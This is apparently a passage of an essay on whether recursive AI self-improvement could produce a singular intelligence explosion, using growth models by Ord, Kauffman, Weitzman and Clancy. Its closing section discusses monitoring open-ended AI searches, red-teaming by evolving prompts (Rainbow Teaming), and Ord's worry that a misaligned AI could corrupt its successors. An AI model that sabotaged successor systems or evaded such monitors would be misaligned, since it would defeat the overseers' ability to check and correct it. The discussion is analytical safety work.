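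Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Singular growth, which passes every finite level before a fixed date, requires both of these:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … eventually exceed any number.

In symbols, growth is singular if and only if ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞. Ord calls the first the Zeno condition and the second the boundlessness condition. If only finitely many rounds finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, ability is still finite on that date. If infinitely many rounds finish but their gains have a finite sum, ability never exceeds a ceiling. If both conditions hold, ability passes every level before time ΣTₙ.

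Growth can be singular, reaching infinity in a finite time, only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Suppose round n takes 1/n years. The first thousand rounds take 7.5 years and the first million take 14.4, but the total time grows without limit, so growth can't be singular however much each round adds. If the first round instead takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into ten years. Growth is then singular even if round n adds only 1/n to ability.

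The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985, with the same arithmetic as Chalmers's "speed explosion". Each doubling of computer speed halves the time AI researchers need for the next doubling, from 24 months to 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, so the whole series takes four years in total.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 46.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but takes a month, as does every one after it. Computers are 32 times as fast as at the start after 46.5 months and about 130,000 times as fast a year later. Growth is still very fast, but the doubling time has stopped shrinking, so there is no longer a date on which speed becomes infinite.

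Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, because the quickest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that rewrites its harness a thousand times a day still runs on the same model. If each round improves AI by a constant factor, he expects four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises.
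3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and AI improves exponentially at a much faster pace.
4. AI approaches a ceiling and its progress levels off.

Only the second phase is an intelligence explosion in the sense that the pace of progress keeps rising. The theorem doesn't establish how long that phase would last or how far AI would advance during it. Progress could be hard to manage even without a singularity, because a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year.

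### When each round is a search

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "Assuming AI research is just hill-climbing" first among fourteen common mistakes. If AI research is instead a search for stepping stones that nobody can foresee, it could fail either condition of Ord's theorem. It would fail the boundlessness condition if it ran out of new things, as Tierra did. It could fail the Zeno condition because each round lasts until someone finds the next stepping stone, and most attempts find nothing.

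Suppose testing an idea takes a week, one idea in a thousand is a stepping stone to better AI researchers, and nobody can tell beforehand which one. The average wait for a stepping stone then depends on how many tests can run at once.

| Ideas tested at once | Average time to find the stepping stone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 years |
| 10 | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 10.5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1.6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 1 week |

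More researchers can eliminate nearly all the waste in an open-ended search if they have the computing power to test their ideas in parallel, though finding the stepping stone still takes at least as long as one test. A planned project in which everyone already knew the right idea would take a week however many researchers it had. The open-ended search starts about a thousand times slower, so it has that much more to gain from automation. Its second phase could therefore be more dramatic than a well-planned project's.

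This advantage lasts only while AI labour and computing power grow faster than the odds of finding a useful idea get worse. If those odds fall from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand in the next round, the company must run ten times as many tests in the same time to find a useful idea as quickly as before.

A minimum length for each test also matters more the further AI has to go. In the earlier example of 100 unforeseeable discoveries, the first takes a year and each one speeds up the next by 5 per cent. If no discovery can take less than a week, they still take about twenty years, only two months more than without the minimum. But a thousand discoveries would take 37 years, compared with about twenty without the minimum.

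### An equation that blows up

In these examples, the odds of success are assumptions. Another approach starts from the fact that many ideas combine earlier ones, so each new idea adds combinations to try.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything that is one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study an equation based on his theory:

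Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ · (1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ · C(Mₜ, i), where i runs from 2 to Mₜ

Mₜ is the number of things that exist at step t, and μ is the share of them that disappears at each step. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that produces something new. If every combination works and nothing disappears, two things become three because they form one pair. Those three form three pairs and one triple, adding four to make seven. The next two totals are 127 and roughly 10³⁸.

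Making successful combinations rarer delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. Growth from two things takes 85 steps to explode if one combination in a hundred works, and 7,800 if one in ten thousand works. Losing old things can prevent the explosion if they disappear fast enough. When one combination in a hundred works, the threshold is a loss of 0.5 per cent of things at each step. Everything dies out at a loss of 1 per cent, while the explosion comes after 167 steps at 0.4 per cent and by step 686 even at 0.4999 per cent. *Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) adds chance to the process, and close to the threshold, whether it ends in explosion or extinction depends on chance.

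Strictly speaking, the numbers never become infinite, because the equation moves in fixed steps and each adds a finite amount. Ord's theorem gives the same answer for any loop with a fixed generation time. A version in continuous time does reach infinity. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), it does so at

t* = t₀ + 1 / (k · ln 2 · 2^M₀)

where M₀ is the number of things at the starting time t₀, and k is a constant for the rate of successful combination. If k is 0.01 a year, five things explode after 4.5 years and six after 2.3. Each additional thing at the start halves the wait.

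Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a model of this kind to explain the Industrial Revolution. People have combined and modified earlier goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and in the model a very long period of slow growth is certain to end in a sudden takeoff. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, the economist Matt Clancy points out a difficulty with the model: income per person has grown at a steady rate for about a hundred years, even though there have never been more things to combine.

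One explanation is that the equation has no term for the number of inventors, so every combination gets tried, even when there are more combinations than atoms in the universe. Cortês and colleagues suggest a variant in which the number of inventors limits how much they can invent and test, but leave it for later work. An economist had built his own model around that limit more than twenty years earlier.

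### When testing sets the limit

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, locates the ultimate limit to growth in our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, since there will be plenty of possible ideas. A simplified version of his model, following Clancy's explanation, is

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + p · min(Uₜ, Rₜ)

Here A is the number of useful ideas, U is the number of pairs of ideas that nobody has tried to combine, R is the number of tests researchers can carry out, and p is the share of tests that succeed. While R is larger than U, researchers can test every untried pair, so the supply of ideas limits the rate of progress. Once U exceeds R, the limit is the number of tests they can carry out.

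Clancy starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 per cent of pairs work. The 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 new pairs, which yield 61 more. The table continues this series and compares it with three limits on testing.

| Tests available in each round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100 | 149 | 210 | 319 | 607 | 1,939 | 18,889 |
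| 10,000 | 100 | 149 | 210 | 310 | 410 | 510 | 610 |
| 50 for each existing idea | 100 | 149 | 210 | 315 | 473 | 710 | 1,065 |
| A quarter of the number of ideas squared | 100 | 125 | 164 | 231 | 364 | 695 | 1,903 |

Unlimited testing produces the same sort of explosion as Kauffman's equation. With a fixed number of tests, researchers soon add 100 ideas every round, so percentage growth slows. If the number of tests rises in proportion to the number of ideas, growth settles at 50 per cent a round. In the last row, testing capacity grows faster than the stock of ideas, and the growth rate rises from 25 per cent in the first round to 174 per cent in the sixth.

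Limits like these can appear suddenly. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, each test costs a million dollars. If the United States had devoted its entire 2020 economy to research, less than a tenth of it would have paid for every test up to round five. In round six, it would have needed more than 150 million tests but could have afforded only 21 million.

The search is equally open-ended in every row, since nobody knows beforehand which pairs will work. The rows differ only in testing capacity. In AI research, that capacity is mainly research compute and the AI labour that prepares and interprets experiments. AI discoveries can increase both, whereas most inventions do little to help people test the next one.

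Better judgement can substitute for more tests. Raising the success rate from 1 per cent to 10 would help as much as having ten times the testing capacity. Clancy quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that useless combinations mostly never occurred to inventors. An AI with a good sense of what is interesting would have the same advantage, which is one reason it matters so much whether AI can learn to choose its own questions.

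The share of successful tests could also fall. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones treats each new combination of ingredients as a recipe whose quality is random. If quality follows a bell curve, beating an average recipe takes two attempts on average, beating one that is one standard deviation above average takes about six, and beating one that is five standard deviations above takes more than three million. But each added ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. In Jones's model the two effects cancel, and growth is steady. This requires researchers to sort through the recipes using almost no resources. If every recipe needed a resource-intensive test, progress would slow.

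The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl doubt that AI could sort through all the combinations of ideas for long, because 266 ideas already have about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. They are surely right that AI couldn't try every combination, but no successful search does that. Picbreeder's users saw only a tiny share of the possible pictures and still found plenty they liked. The economists' argument shows that a combinatorial explosion must end eventually, and they accept that AI could speed up invention for a while first.

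### Conditions for slowing, feeding or spreading an explosion

Open-endedness doesn't by itself prevent an intelligence explosion. It makes progress wasteful and hard to predict, but more research labour can compensate for the waste.

Open-ended research would slow an explosion if the useful tests took a long time and couldn't run in parallel, if the share of successful ideas fell faster than testing capacity rose, or if people still had to judge what was worth keeping. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* discusses economic models in which automating invention makes growth accelerate only if the automation is complete. A search that relied on people to choose among its results would not meet that condition.

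An open-ended search would feed an intelligence explosion if it kept making discoveries that improved the search itself, even if such discoveries were uncommon. They might reduce the compute that experiments need, let researchers use small models to predict the behaviour of large ones, or improve the AI's judgement. Breeding a picture of a skull on Picbreeder didn't make anyone better at breeding pictures, but a new training method can make every AI researcher better at looking for the next one, even if its inventor was studying something else.

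Open-endedness could also spread an explosion over many developers, because a leader that depends on unforeseen stepping stones can miss one that a weaker competitor recognises. This could offset the effect Ord warns of, in which recursive self-improvement widens the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind it, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If each round of self-improvement took a week, a three-month lead would amount to thirteen rounds.

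Suppose a leading company tests 1,000 ideas a week with copies of one model, while ten rivals test 100 each with ten different models. One idea in a thousand is the next stepping stone, and each model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to recognise it. The leader finds it in 1.6 weeks on average if its model can recognise it, and the rivals together take 2.5 weeks if five of their models can. But the leader has a 50 per cent chance of never finding it, while the chance that all ten rivals miss it is only 1 in 1,024.

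The example favours the rivals because it assumes that their models' blind spots are unrelated. Real models learn from much the same text, and 25 of them produced very similar metaphors about time. The leader could also use several different models itself. The benefit comes from variety, whether within one company or across several, and rivals would gain from each other's variety only if they published their discoveries or copied one another's. A secretive company with ten truly different research programmes might get the benefit of variety while keeping its discoveries from rivals.

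### Jumps that are hard to forecast

If each idea has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a stepping stone, a company that tests 100 ideas a week needs 10.5 weeks on average to find one. About one search in ten succeeds in the first week, and one in ten takes longer than 23 weeks, so progress would come in irregular jumps even if nothing about the company changed. With 10,000 tests a week, nearly every search would succeed in the first week. If AI labour kept growing faster than the odds worsened, progress might therefore become smoother as it got faster, except where it depended on a few very rare ideas.

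Benchmarks would make the jumps look more abrupt than they are. An idea raises a benchmark score only when it makes AI better at some task, and many stepping stones don't at first. For example, some ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent scored worse than their own parents. A search might accumulate such ideas while its scores stay flat, then improve a lot when one more idea connects them. Someone who watched only the scores would think research had stalled and then suddenly recovered.

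An explosion can also follow smooth growth with no warning in the shape of the curve. In one version of Kauffman's equation, single things can also give rise to new ones, as when someone improves a toy without borrowing from any other invention. Cortês and colleagues set this growth at 1 per cent a step and made combinations very unlikely to succeed. The number of things grew almost perfectly exponentially for about 200 steps, then exploded once there were roughly 17.

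Early measurements could also wrongly suggest that growth will be singular. In Solomonoff's example, growth is the same with and without the one-month minimum for the first 46.5 months, but without the minimum it would reach infinity at 48 months. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 might look like the beginning of a singularity. If the pattern continued for a year, AI would improve about 300-fold, but growth would never become singular, because the growth rate would rise by only 10 percentage points each month.

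According to Ord, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how growth continues, because the conditions in his theorem concern the whole series of rounds and a bad stretch can be followed by a better one. A returns ratio above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning. For an open-ended search, it would also help to track how many ideas fail for each one that works, to see whether the search is getting harder. Knowing how long the shortest useful test takes would show how much shorter the rounds could still become.

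### Keeping an open-ended search safe

People who run an open-ended search have only indirect control over what it finds. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the result that the designers hope for, the behaviour that the program rewards, and the goals that the resulting agents pursue. If we imagine that evolution was meant to produce beneficial intelligence, all three differed. It rewarded only survival and reproduction, and it produced people who enjoy sex and use birth control. Designers in ordinary machine learning try to specify what they want directly in the reward, whereas in an open-ended search the reward is closer to a guess about which conditions might produce something good.

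We are fortunate that our goals differ from what evolution rewarded, since a society devoted only to having as many children as possible would have little room for art, justice or curiosity. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore think it may be desirable for agents to develop goals that differ from what the search rewarded. But those goals could just as easily be bad, and the paper leaves open whether intelligent agents would tend to arrive at anything like human morality.

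Tighter control would probably also prevent helpful discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, researchers study whatever interests them and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, an agency assigns every project and restricts what researchers tell each other, which probably prevents most discoveries, both helpful and harmful.

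Attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but the cane toads people released in Australia to solve one problem caused great ecological damage without solving it. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing how predictable artificial searches are by running one, splitting it into several copies with different random events, and measuring how far the copies drift apart. A trial run would be a useful guide to the safety of the real one only if the copies ended up in similar places. The paper offers few confident recommendations, which was appropriate given how few such experiments anyone had done.

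*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that open-ended AI is unpredictable by definition. It relies on the novelty condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition, but that condition describes an observer who stops learning at some point. Under the definition's learnability condition, observers who keep watching get better at predicting. A system can also be hard to predict without being dangerous, as with the coin-toss counter, which meets the definition but can't hurt anyone.

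Their more practical worry is that safety tests go out of date because the system continues to change after passing them. Short generation times would make this much worse. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a similar study of a system that improved every week would describe a version eleven rounds old.

Sheth and colleagues also think that open-ended AI can't be safe, fast and novel at once. They illustrate this claim with a triangle but don't prove it. The claim seems right as long as checking a new result takes longer than producing it, though automated checking could weaken it. They suggest having a monitor that uses little compute look at everything and pass doubtful cases to people or to monitors that use more. They would also keep the search close to what is known to be safe, and limit how complicated its results get so that people can still understand them.

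Most of these measures would lengthen each round. Requiring a month of checks before each new system could help build the next would have the same effect as the one-month minimum in Solomonoff's example. Progress could not speed up through ever shorter rounds, but each round could still bring a larger gain than the last. Ord considers large gains per release dangerous in themselves, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems. His list of possible restrictions includes limits on how much capability may rise each month, which would address this danger more directly than a waiting period.

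Clune, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on safe open-ended search, still thinks that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks. But he argues that the benefits of self-improving AI outweigh those risks, and that because it is inevitable, people who care about safety should help build it. He says open-ended search can also find faults in models. One of his examples is Rainbow Teaming, which evolves a wide variety of prompts to find those that make a model misbehave, so that developers can train the model to resist them.

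Open-ended search is a good way to find serious faults, because nearly any serious fault is worth finding and nobody has to know in advance what it looks like. But developers also need to know whether any are left, and a search may stop finding faults even if some remain, because it has run out of ways to look for them.

Ord doesn't mention Clune, but the dangers he lists amount to an objection to Clune's case. Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond, and a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Ord says such dangers could be strong reasons not to pursue recursive self-improvement at all. Even if somebody will eventually build self-improving AI, another company working on it could bring the date forward and leave less time to prepare. Clune could reply that during a delay people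 would go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. His case still requires his company's safety work to reduce the danger by more than its progress on self-improvement increases it, and he doesn't estimate either amount.
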